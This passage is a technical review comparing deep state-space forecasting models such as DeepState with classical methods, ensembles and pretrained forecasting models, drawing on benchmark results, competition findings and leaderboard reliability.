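DeepState does best where histories are short and the series have strong cycles. With two weeks of electricity data, its loss is 28% lower than that of ETS at the median and half as large at the 90% quantile. Two more weeks of data hardly change its score, because the daily and weekly cycles are built into its equations. DeepAR must learn the cycles from the data, and on electricity it improves as the history grows. When Rangapuram and colleagues updated the models daily and forecast only one day ahead, DeepAR was slightly better than DeepState on both electricity (0.075 against 0.083 at the median) and traffic (0.161 against 0.167).

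On monthly tourism, DeepState has the worst score of the four, with a median loss 48% above that of ETS. One possible reason is that DeepState adds a seasonal amount to the level, while ETS can multiply the level by a seasonal factor. Multiplying may fit tourist numbers better because their seasonal swings often widen as the total grows. Rangapuram and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They gave DeepState a trend and a month-of-year cycle, so a missing yearly pattern doesn't explain the result.

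The spare parts result shows that the median loss can be misleading. Predicting zero demand every month would give a median loss of exactly 1, better than all four methods. Suppose a part sells five units in one month out of five and none in the others. Predicting the mean, one unit, gives a loss of 1.6, close to the scores of ETS and ARIMA. The median of such demand is zero, but a Gaussian forecast has its median at the mean. At the 90% quantile, which matters more for deciding how much to stock, predicting zero would give a loss of 1.8, and DeepState's 0.935 is the best result.

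### Did the classical methods get the same information?

Rangapuram and colleagues gave both neural models the hour of the day, the day of the week, the day of the month and a label for each series. DeepState's equations also included daily and weekly cycles. The paper mentions only an hour-of-day cycle for ETS and ARIMA, and attributes their poor results to an inability to learn patterns shared by many series.

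The missing weekly cycle is another explanation for at least part of the gap. Suppose a lane is 10% occupied at 8 a.m. on weekdays and 4% occupied at 8 a.m. on weekends. A model with only a daily cycle does best by predicting 10% every morning. Over a week, its errors total 12 percentage points, while the actual occupancies total 58, so its median loss is 0.21 even if the traffic is perfectly regular. A model that distinguishes weekdays from weekends would make no error. A loss of 0.21 can't explain all of ETS's loss of 0.5 to 0.6 on traffic, but it is larger than DeepState's entire loss of 0.168.

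In the GluonTS library's benchmark, Alexandrov and colleagues also tested Prophet, a regression on a trend, seasonal cycles and holidays that can combine a daily cycle with a weekly one. On traffic, Prophet had a CRPS of 0.273, compared with 0.462 for ETS and 0.127 for DeepAR. This is consistent with the idea that the weekly cycle accounts for much of ETS's error, though Prophet differs from ETS in other ways. Fitting DeepState's equations to each series separately, without a network, would be a cleaner test. Existing versions of exponential smoothing with two seasonal cycles would also have been a fairer baseline.

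ARIMA's results on electricity depend even more on the experiment. In *Interpretable Latent Variables in Deep State Space Models*, its total error was 34% of consumption, against 8% for both DeepAR and DeepState and 7% for the paper's own deep state-space model. But in the benchmark by Alexandrov and colleagues, an automatic ARIMA had a CRPS of 0.056 on the 370 customers, better than DeepAR's 0.065. NPTS, the simple method that draws from past values, did slightly better than ARIMA, at 0.055. A longer history, a shorter horizon or a correctly specified seasonal cycle could each explain ARIMA's better result in the second experiment. ARIMA software usually includes a seasonal cycle only if the user supplies its length, so this one setting can determine whether ARIMA is a strong baseline or a very weak one.

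### Forecasting many series jointly

De Bézenac and colleagues compared the Normalizing Kalman Filter (NKF) with four classical methods that forecast several series at once. The strongest was usually a vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the past values of all of them. With 370 customers, the model has 136,900 coefficients for each past hour it uses, so the regularised version adds a penalty that sets most of them to zero. The scores are CRPS-Sum, averaged over three runs.

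| Data set | Best classical method | DeepState variant | NKF | DeepAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Solar | 0.51 | 0.415 | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| Electricity | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Wikipedia | 3.1 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.127 |
| Traffic | 0.15 | 0.123 | 0.10 | 0.055 |

The regularised autoregression is the best classical method on every dataset except exchange rates, where an ordinary vector autoregression and a multivariate version of exponential smoothing tie for first place. Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, so the latest value is nearly the best possible forecast and a neural network has little left to learn.

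On electricity, the regularised autoregression slightly beats the DeepState variant, so a network that sets the parameters of a linear model does not always beat a well-regularised linear model. NKF does much better than both, scoring 0.016 against 0.025 for the autoregression and 0.026 for the DeepState variant. On Wikipedia, the autoregression would need four million coefficients per past day, and its score of 3.1 suggests the fit failed. The other three classical methods stopped with numerical errors.

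On traffic, DeepAR beat every classical method as well as NKF, so a neural network can come out ahead there without any state-space model.

De Bézenac and colleagues describe the multivariate exponential smoothing model as NKF without its two neural networks. This classical model scored 0.88 on electricity, 34 times the score of the DeepState variant. That gap is too large to attribute to the networks alone. DeepState models each customer separately, with built-in daily and weekly cycles, while the classical model has to estimate the dependence among all 370 customers from the same data. A separate classical model for each customer would have been a stronger baseline.

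### Models with non-linear or switching dynamics

Li and colleagues tested their model against DeepAR and SARIMAX, a seasonal ARIMA model that can use external variables. They chose the SARIMAX settings by grid search and standardised each series before computing the CRPS.

| Data set | SARIMAX | DeepAR | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.13 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Traffic | 1.58 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

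Both neural models have about half the score of SARIMAX, and their scores differ by only 3%. But the absolute values are puzzling. If standardising means giving each series a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a forecaster that always predicts the series' long-run distribution can expect a CRPS of at most $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. On electricity the new model only matches that limit, and on traffic all three methods are well above it. Either Li and colleagues scaled or averaged the scores in an unusual way, the test weeks varied far more than the rest of the data, or the forecasts were poor. In any of these cases, the result is weak evidence that deep models beat a competent classical forecast.

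Neither Kurle and colleagues' test of their particle-filter model nor *Deep Explicit Duration Switching Models for Time Series* (2021) included a classical method. The 2021 paper presents a model that switches between regimes and learns how long each one lasts. It uses the same test, so its CRPS for the single long forecast can be compared with the earlier results. The particle-filter row uses the better of that model's two versions on each data set, which biases the comparison in that model's favor.

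| Model | Exchange rates | Solar | Electricity | Traffic | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.019 | 0.440 | 0.062 | 0.138 | 0.855 |
| DeepState | 0.017 | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.131 | 0.338 |
| Particle filter, better version | 0.014 | 0.358 | 0.091 | 0.175 | 0.283 |
| Duration-switching model | 0.013 | 0.419 | 0.066 | 0.129 | 0.318 |

Here DeepAR beats DeepState on electricity, reversing the earlier result. This fits the earlier pattern if the longer training history gave DeepAR enough data to learn the cycles. The duration-switching model comes close to DeepAR on electricity without any built-in seasonal pattern, and in one plotted example it learned day and night regimes whose lengths add up to 24 hours. No model performs best on more than two of the five data sets.

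More recent work has mostly continued to omit classical baselines. K²VAE, for example, is compared with 11 models, all of them neural networks. On the 370-customer electricity data with a 24-hour horizon, K²VAE has a CRPS of 0.053, and the best competitor, a diffusion model, scores 0.051. The ARIMA score of 0.056 from 2019 comes from a different experiment, so it can't be ranked against these, but it is close enough that leaving ARIMA out is hard to justify.

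### How stable are the rankings?

The 2018 DeepState results for electricity and traffic come from one test week, with one number per method and no spread over training runs. Hundreds of series don't make up for having only one week, since a holiday or heatwave affects most series at once. DeepAR's median loss on traffic was 0.177 with two weeks of training data, 0.126 with three (better than DeepState's 0.170) and 0.219 with four. More data shouldn't make a model that much worse, so chance in the training or in the choice of dates probably had a large effect.

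In *Interpretable Latent Variables in Deep State Space Models*, DeepState's error varied by about 10% across four training runs on both electricity and traffic. That is more than its 7% lead over ETS at the median on quarterly tourism, but far less than its lead on hourly traffic.

Tuning is harder to judge. De Bézenac and colleagues chose settings on a validation period, and Li and colleagues searched the settings of SARIMAX, but neither paper's main text gives the number of settings tried for each method. Rangapuram and colleagues and Li and colleagues both ran DeepAR through Amazon's commercial service. Alexandrov and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping each method's settings the same on all data sets, and they concluded that no method dominated. Because developers know their own model best, small leads over a competitor they ran themselves deserve little weight.

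### The 2020 re-examination on sales data

Jung and colleagues at the South Korean internet company NAVER tried to avoid these weaknesses by using 1,725 days of sales from 6,032 online shops, ten separate test weeks and up to 72 settings for each model. They also argued that electricity and traffic data are unusually predictable, so a new model tested only on those data and against few baselines can look better than it is.

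The table gives the root mean squared error, the mean absolute percentage error and the average quantile loss at 10% and 90%. The linear regression and the multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, received only past sales as input.

| Model | Root mean squared error | Percentage error | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 72.2 | 26.7% | – |
| Linear regression | 73.2 | 30.0% | – |
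| DeepAR | 76.7 | 28.4% | 0.132 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 79.1 | 31.8% | 0.165 |
| DeepState | 79.1 | 31.4% | 0.152 |
| Moving average | 79.3 | 34.8% | – |
| Prophet | 82.2 | 41.5% | 0.194 |

DeepState's point forecasts were no better than those of seasonal ARIMA and barely better than those of a moving average. Its quantile loss was 8% lower than ARIMA's, but scores varied by more than that between test weeks. DeepAR's quantile loss was 20% lower than ARIMA's. The paper's pessimistic title therefore applies mainly to point forecasts, because the perceptron and the regression produced no distributions to compare.

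DeepState was also difficult to tune. Jung and colleagues report each model's best average score, which favours a model with erratic results. Across all the settings they tried, DeepState's root mean squared error averaged 94 with its usual level, trend and weekly components. When the network also had to learn the transition and emission matrices, the average rose to 142, with a standard deviation of 132. They blame overfitting and the fact that many different matrices can fit the data equally well. A forecaster who picked a typical setting would have done clearly worse than one who used a tuned seasonal ARIMA.

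Jung and colleagues removed every shop that had a day without sales after the start of 2019, which biases the sales data toward steady sellers with long histories. Simple methods work well on such series. The data leave out new products and irregular demand, where sharing information between series should help most.

### A later test on single series

Koochali, Tahaei and colleagues (2024), in *VAEneu*, tested DeepState again when they compared their own model with 12 others on 12 data sets, including household electricity use, river flow and sunspots. They trained each model three times and kept the GluonTS library's default settings. Prophet had a lower (better) CRPS than DeepState on eight of the 12 data sets. Prophet scored 0.35 on household electricity against DeepState's 0.72, but DeepState did better on sunspots, with 9.9 against 22. Over all the data sets, Prophet and DeepState were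 in the weaker of two statistically distinct groups, and DeepAR was in the stronger one.

Each data set contained only one series, so DeepState couldn't learn from related series, which is the main reason to add the network. The default settings probably hurt it too, since it was sensitive to its settings in the sales test. Koochali and colleagues therefore show how DeepState performs with default settings on a single series, a use that Rangapuram and colleagues didn't recommend.

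### When the classical method is the better choice

Forecasters have little reason to choose a deep state-space model for one series or a few unrelated ones. The same holds for series close to a random walk, where a local-level model already captures nearly all the useful information in past values. For monthly or quarterly business data with one seasonal cycle and years of history, ETS and ARIMA are at least the right starting point. In the benchmark by Alexandrov and colleagues, they beat all three neural models on monthly and quarterly competition data, although DeepState wasn't among those models.

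The case for a deep state-space model is strongest when there are hundreds of related series with short histories, several overlapping cycles, and known influences such as prices or promotions. Even then, a fair comparison needs a classical model with the same cycles and external variables, and published comparisons rarely include one. Computing time can also favour the network when there are many series. Automatic ARIMA has to search for a separate model for each series, and on the traffic and Wikipedia data it failed to finish within 24 hours on an eight-core machine, while Alexandrov and colleagues could train and run most of the neural models in under an hour.

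## How do they compare with ensembles and pretrained forecasting models?

A forecaster can get a distribution without building a random state into the model, either by combining several forecasts or by using a model pretrained on other series. Both approaches have done well in public competitions and benchmarks, where deep state-space models rarely appear.

### Two kinds of ensemble

The word "ensemble" covers two different practices. A method combination averages the forecasts of different methods, such as exponential smoothing and ARIMA, because their errors partly cancel. A deep ensemble averages copies of one neural network. As *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023) describes it, the copies train on the same data from different random seeds, and each outputs its own mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. (The ensemble Kalman filter is neither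 of these, since its samples track the state within a single model.)

If the $M$ copies have equal weight and $\bar\mu$ is the average of their means, the variance of the combined distribution splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{spread within members}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The first part represents noise in the data, and the second represents uncertainty about the network itself. *Ensemble Neural Networks for Remaining Useful Life (RUL) Prediction* (2023) applies this split to LSTMs that predict how long a jet engine will last, and treats a large second part as a sign that the network was not trained on similar data. But disagreement between the copies can't reveal an error they all share. For example, if the inputs leave out a promotion, every copy will miss the resulting peak in sales, and their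 forecasts may still be close together.

### Averaging densities or quantiles

If an ensemble's two members forecast $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and $\mathcal N(2,1)$, averaging their densities gives a mixture with mean 1 and variance 2. The variance within members contributes 1, and the variance between their means contributes the other 1. Averaging their quantiles instead gives $\mathcal N(1,1)$, with variance 1, because if $z$ is the standard normal quantile at some level, the members' quantiles are $z$ and $2+z$, which average to $1+z$.

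| Combination | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the densities | 2 | −1.65 to 3.65 |
| Average of the quantiles | 1 | −0.96 to 2.96 |

The wider interval may look safer, but if the members are already calibrated, it is too wide. For any outcome $y$,

$$(\bar\mu-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The members have average variance $V$ and average disagreement $D$. When each member's predicted variance matches its own squared error on average, the first term on the right averages $V$. The combined centre then has a mean squared error of $V-D$, because averaging cancels some of the error. But the density average has a variance of $V+D$, which adds the disagreement instead of subtracting it.

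For example, suppose sales depend on the weather, a promotion and noise, each with variance 1. One forecaster knows only the weather's effect, and another knows only the promotion's. Both give a variance of 2, and both are calibrated. The average of their means has an error variance of 1.5, but the density average has a variance of 2.5 on average, and its 95% intervals cover about 98.5% of outcomes. The quantile average has a variance of 2 and covers 97.6%, so it is also too wide, though less so. Someone who knew both effects could do better than either average by adding them, which would give a forecast with a variance of 1.

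The extra width helps when the members are overconfident, as copies of a neural network may be when their predictions leave out uncertainty about their weights. The density average has the right variance if the members' variances are less than their squared error by exactly $2D$, but training does not ensure this. In the comparison of weight-uncertainty methods described earlier, the coverage of 90% intervals was further from 90% for an ensemble than for Monte Carlo dropout.

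Density averaging lets planners simulate whole paths from the combined forecast, whereas quantile averaging gives only a separate distribution for each step. To simulate a path from a density average, a forecaster picks a member at random and uses it to generate the whole path, which preserves that member's dependence between steps.

### What the M4 and M5 competitions found

The M4 forecasting competition tested 61 methods. Its organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, reported that 12 of the 17 most accurate were combinations, mostly of statistical models. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than a simple average of three exponential smoothing methods.

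The winner, by Slawek Smyl, joined exponential smoothing to a recurrent network. Smoothing equations track a level $\ell_t$ and seasonal factors $s_t$ for each series, with smoothing rates fitted to that series. An LSTM that all the series share then supplies what the smoothing leaves out:

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t\,s_{t+h}\,\exp\big(\mathrm{NN}(\cdot)_h\big)$$

The network's input is a window of recent values divided by the level and seasonal factors. Gradient descent fits the smoothing rates and the network's weights together. The final forecast averages many trained copies, so the winner was also an ensemble. Its point forecasts were nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' simple combination.

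The 95% intervals from Smyl's method covered 94.8% of outcomes, in a competition where intervals were commonly too narrow. Like DeepState, the method combines a neural network with smoothing equations, but its state is not random and it does not use the equations to derive a variance. Instead, Smyl trained networks to output the interval's endpoints directly, using a loss based on the interval score. The runner-up, a weighted combination of mostly statistical methods, also achieved coverage within about a percentage point of 95%. These figures are averages over all series and horizons, so intervals that were too wide in some cases could have offset intervals that were too narrow in others.

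M5 used daily sales at Walmart. The winner of the accuracy part averaged several models built from gradient-boosted decision trees and beat the best exponential smoothing benchmark by more than 20%. Third place went to an average of 43 recurrent networks adapted from DeepAR. In a separate part, entrants forecast nine quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, and tree-based models also led. That ranking used a scaled quantile loss, so it is weaker evidence about calibration than M4's coverage figures. Xie and colleagues attribute some of the success of the leading methods in both competitions to learning across many series, which is also the purpose of the network in DeepState.

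### Deep state-space models against deep ensembles

Few direct comparisons exist. The closest work, *Deep state space models for remaining useful life estimation* (2026), presents a linear Gaussian state-space model for predicting the remaining life of machines as an alternative to deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. A neural network turns the sensor readings into a control variable that drives the state, and the Kalman filter computes the exact likelihood for training. One model gives the whole distribution without repeated training or sampling, but the distribution has to be Gaussian.

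That work tested its model on data from a turbofan engine and a dust filter. The two studies of ensembles also used turbofan data, but one used NASA's original simulated dataset and the other a newer version with complete flights and more realistic wear. We can't tell from scores on different versions which method is better calibrated. A useful test would run both methods on the same engine data, with the same neural network processing the sensor readings, and report coverage.

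A state-space model with one set of trained weights represents noise in the state and the observations, while disagreement among an ensemble's members represents uncertainty about the weights. A forecaster could include both by training DeepState ten times and averaging the densities, but this would take ten times as much training compute. Besher and colleagues compared a broader range of ways to represent uncertainty and found that no single approach was best across settings.

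### What pretraining replaces

Pretrained models handle uncertainty about the process in another way. Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), in *Timestral*, which introduces a family of pretrained transformers, describe the ideal forecast as an average over every process $f$ that could have produced the history:

$$p(y_{t+1:t+H}\mid y_{1:t})=\int p(y_{t+1:t+H}\mid y_{1:t},f)\;p(f\mid y_{1:t})\,df$$

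This integral averages the processes' densities, with weights that depend on how well each process explains the data. If every training series comes from a process drawn at random from some collection, a network that minimises the log loss learns to approximate the integral. With the quantile loss, it learns the quantiles of the averaged distribution at each future step. The network infers the plausible processes from a new series' history, so forecasting that series doesn't require fitting a new model.

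Pretrained forecasting models learn from their training data the assumptions that a state-space model specifies in its equations. Petralia and colleagues point out that training series with too much unpredictable variation make the forecasts too wide for regular series, while training series with too little make the model overconfident. A forecaster can correct the state-noise variance in a local-level model, but a pretrained network has no comparable parameter to adjust, so the forecaster must recalibrate or retrain it.

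### GIFT-Eval and fev-bench in late 2026

Most of the comparisons are on two public leaderboards. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) has 97 combinations of data set, frequency and horizon. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks, 46 of them with covariates. Both compare models with the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier.

The table combines results from Petralia and colleagues, as of mid-October 2026, with those of Shchur and colleagues. On GIFT-Eval, the CRPS is relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better. The fev-bench skill score is the average reduction in quantile loss relative to the same baseline, so higher is better.

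| Model | Type | GIFT-Eval CRPS | fev-bench skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | Pretrained | 0.446 | 50.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | Pretrained | 0.456 | 49.0% |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 0.485 | 47.3% |
| FlowState | Pretrained, structured state-space layers | 0.487 | 39.9% |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 0.489 | 42.6% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Network trained on each task | – | 32.2% |
| Statistical ensemble | ETS, ARIMA and two relatives | – | 20.7% |
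| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 1 | 0% |

The statistical ensemble is a strong method. Petropoulos and Svetunkov, who designed it, came sixth in M4 by taking the median of four models' forecasts and interval endpoints. But Chronos-2's quantile loss on fev-bench is about a third lower than the ensemble's. The ensemble failed to produce a forecast on four tasks and received the baseline's score there, but this makes little difference, because its skill score would be about 21.5% if it had done as well on those tasks as on the rest. It may still have the problem described in the previous section on hourly data, since standard ETS and ARIMA software handles only one seasonal cycle.

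FlowState, whose structured state-space layers have no random state, nearly matches Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval but scores well below it on fev-bench. FlowState's two scores come from different versions of the model. Some of the gap on fev-bench is probably due to covariates, which FlowState ignores. On the 42 fev-bench tasks whose covariates change over time, Chronos-2 scored 47.0% with them and 40.9% without.

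The original GIFT-Eval paper has the fullest results for ARIMA alone, which are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast. PatchTST is a transformer trained separately on each data set.

| Model in 2024 | Short horizon | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| DeepAR | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| PatchTST | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
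| Moirai-Large, pretrained | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

On the *BOOM leaderboard*, which covers data from monitoring computer systems, automatic ETS had a point error 16% below that of a naive forecast, but its CRPS was almost twice the naive forecast's. This gap between point and distribution accuracy suggests that the ETS distributions were badly wrong on at least some series, although the scores don't show what was wrong with them. ARIMA's CRPS was 26% below the naive forecast's, and that of Toto, a pretrained model, was 62% below.

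No deep model with a random hidden state is among the 17 baselines of Aksu and colleagues, the 21 models of Shchur and colleagues or the models that Petralia and colleagues compared. DeepAR, the closest relative, appears in the two benchmark papers. These comparisons therefore provide no direct evidence about how DeepState, the Normalizing Kalman Filter or their successors would rank. GIFT-Eval would also be an incomplete test for DeepState, which needs covariates known in advance, because the few GIFT-Eval data sets with covariates supply only past values. The fev-bench tasks in which prices, promotions or weather are known in advance would suit DeepState better.

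### How much do the rankings mean?

Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, found that the top ten entries on GIFT-Eval on 7 September were all agentic pipelines, which select or combine several forecasters for each series. Nine of the ten declared no code for reproducing their results. *TW3Cast* (2026) describes a related design, in which a fixed router sends forecasting tasks to several lightly retrained models.

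Petralia and colleagues report that Timestral-209M leads both boards on every metric, but their comparison leaves out these pipelines. In November, Sikder and Pillutla found the model 11th on GIFT-Eval and fourth on fev-bench. They also found that most places on these boards mean little. GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations come from only 28 data sets, and results within a data set are correlated. Two leading entries would have to be about 6.8 rank places apart for a standard test to detect the difference 80% of the time, but neighbours are typically 0.9 places apart. On fev-bench, no neighbouring pair in the top ten differed significantly.

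The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. GIFT-Eval orders entries by their average rank on point forecasts, so a new entry can change the order of two others whose results haven't changed. Under that rule, only three entries are statistically tied for first. If entries are ranked by average relative error instead, 17 are tied, including TimesFM-3, a single pretrained model with public weights. It is therefore unclear whether a pipeline is better than one good pretrained model. With average relative error, a difference has to be around 5% to be detectable. Timestral's point error is 0.5% below that of its closest rival in the comparison by Petralia and colleagues, which is far too small a difference to detect, and 6% below FlowState's, which is probably a real difference.

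The way a model is run can change its error by more than the gap between top-ranked models. When Sikder and Pillutla cut the history to 512 steps, the errors of TimesFM-2.5 and Toto rose by 15%, while the spread in error among the top ten models on the same tasks was 12%.

Both leaderboards also compute their probability scores from nine quantiles between 10% and 90%, so a high rank is not evidence that a model's 95% intervals are reliable. The calibration studies described earlier found large errors at particular horizons even in models that were good on average.

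### Test data in the training data

Benchmarks use public data, which developers also use to train pretrained models, so a model may be tested on data it was trained on. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026) cites a study of 401 data sets used across 22 pretrained models, in which only 6% of the data sets were absent from every model's training data. Hyndman adds that leakage can be indirect. Training a model on data that show how the pandemic affected one set of shops gives it information about the test period of another set, even if the two share no data.

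The leaderboards rely on developers to declare any overlap between training and test data. On GIFT-Eval, 17 of 130 registered entries declared leaked test data, none of them in the top ten. Shchur and colleagues replace a model's score on an affected task with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model. This applied to 28% of the tasks for Moirai-2.0 and 10% for TimesFM-2.5. When they instead excluded Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks with a declared overlap for any other model, the ranking of the remaining models didn't change.

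Declared leakage is thus unlikely to explain the lead over statistical methods, but the check can't detect undeclared overlap. Petralia and colleagues provide separate evidence: a version of Chronos-2 trained only on artificial series was only slightly less accurate than the full model. In the cleanest test, developers submit forecasts before the outcomes exist, which rules out both direct and indirect leakage. However, Shchur and colleagues note that the results take months.

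### When to fit a model to one's own series

In 2024, networks trained on the user's data, such as PatchTST, still scored better than pretrained models at medium and long horizons. In the later fev-bench results, every pretrained model in the main comparison scored better than the best such network. Accuracy on ordinary series is therefore no longer a strong general reason to train a network from scratch.

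Unusual data can be a reason to fit a model instead of using a pretrained one. Xie and colleagues list differences in sampling rate, noise, covariates and horizon that can make a pretrained model unsuitable without further adaptation. Predicting how long a machine will last is a plausible example, because the useful information lies in sensor readings and past failures from that type of machine. Covariates favour fitted models less than they used to, since Chronos-2 and Timestral accept values known in advance, such as planned prices.

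A fitted state-space model also has advantages that leaderboards don't measure, such as handling long gaps and noisy sensors. It generates joint paths, which can be summed to forecast totals, whereas Timestral outputs separate quantiles for each step. Beyond 1,024 steps, Timestral feeds its own medians back in as if they were data. The same practice made later intervals too narrow in the local-level example.

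Hyndman recommends testing candidates on the organisation's own data by forecasting repeatedly from successive dates and comparing the results with a properly built statistical baseline. Hyndman also lists low cost as an advantage of statistical models, but measured running times don't always support this. In tests by Shchur and colleagues, the statistical ensemble took a median of 147 seconds per 100 series and the network trained on each task took 829 seconds, while Chronos-2 took 0.8 seconds on a graphics processor. Timestral's smallest version can forecast about 100 series a second on one ordinary processor core. The comparison may be different for a single ETS model, or for an organisation that would have to depend on an outside supplier.
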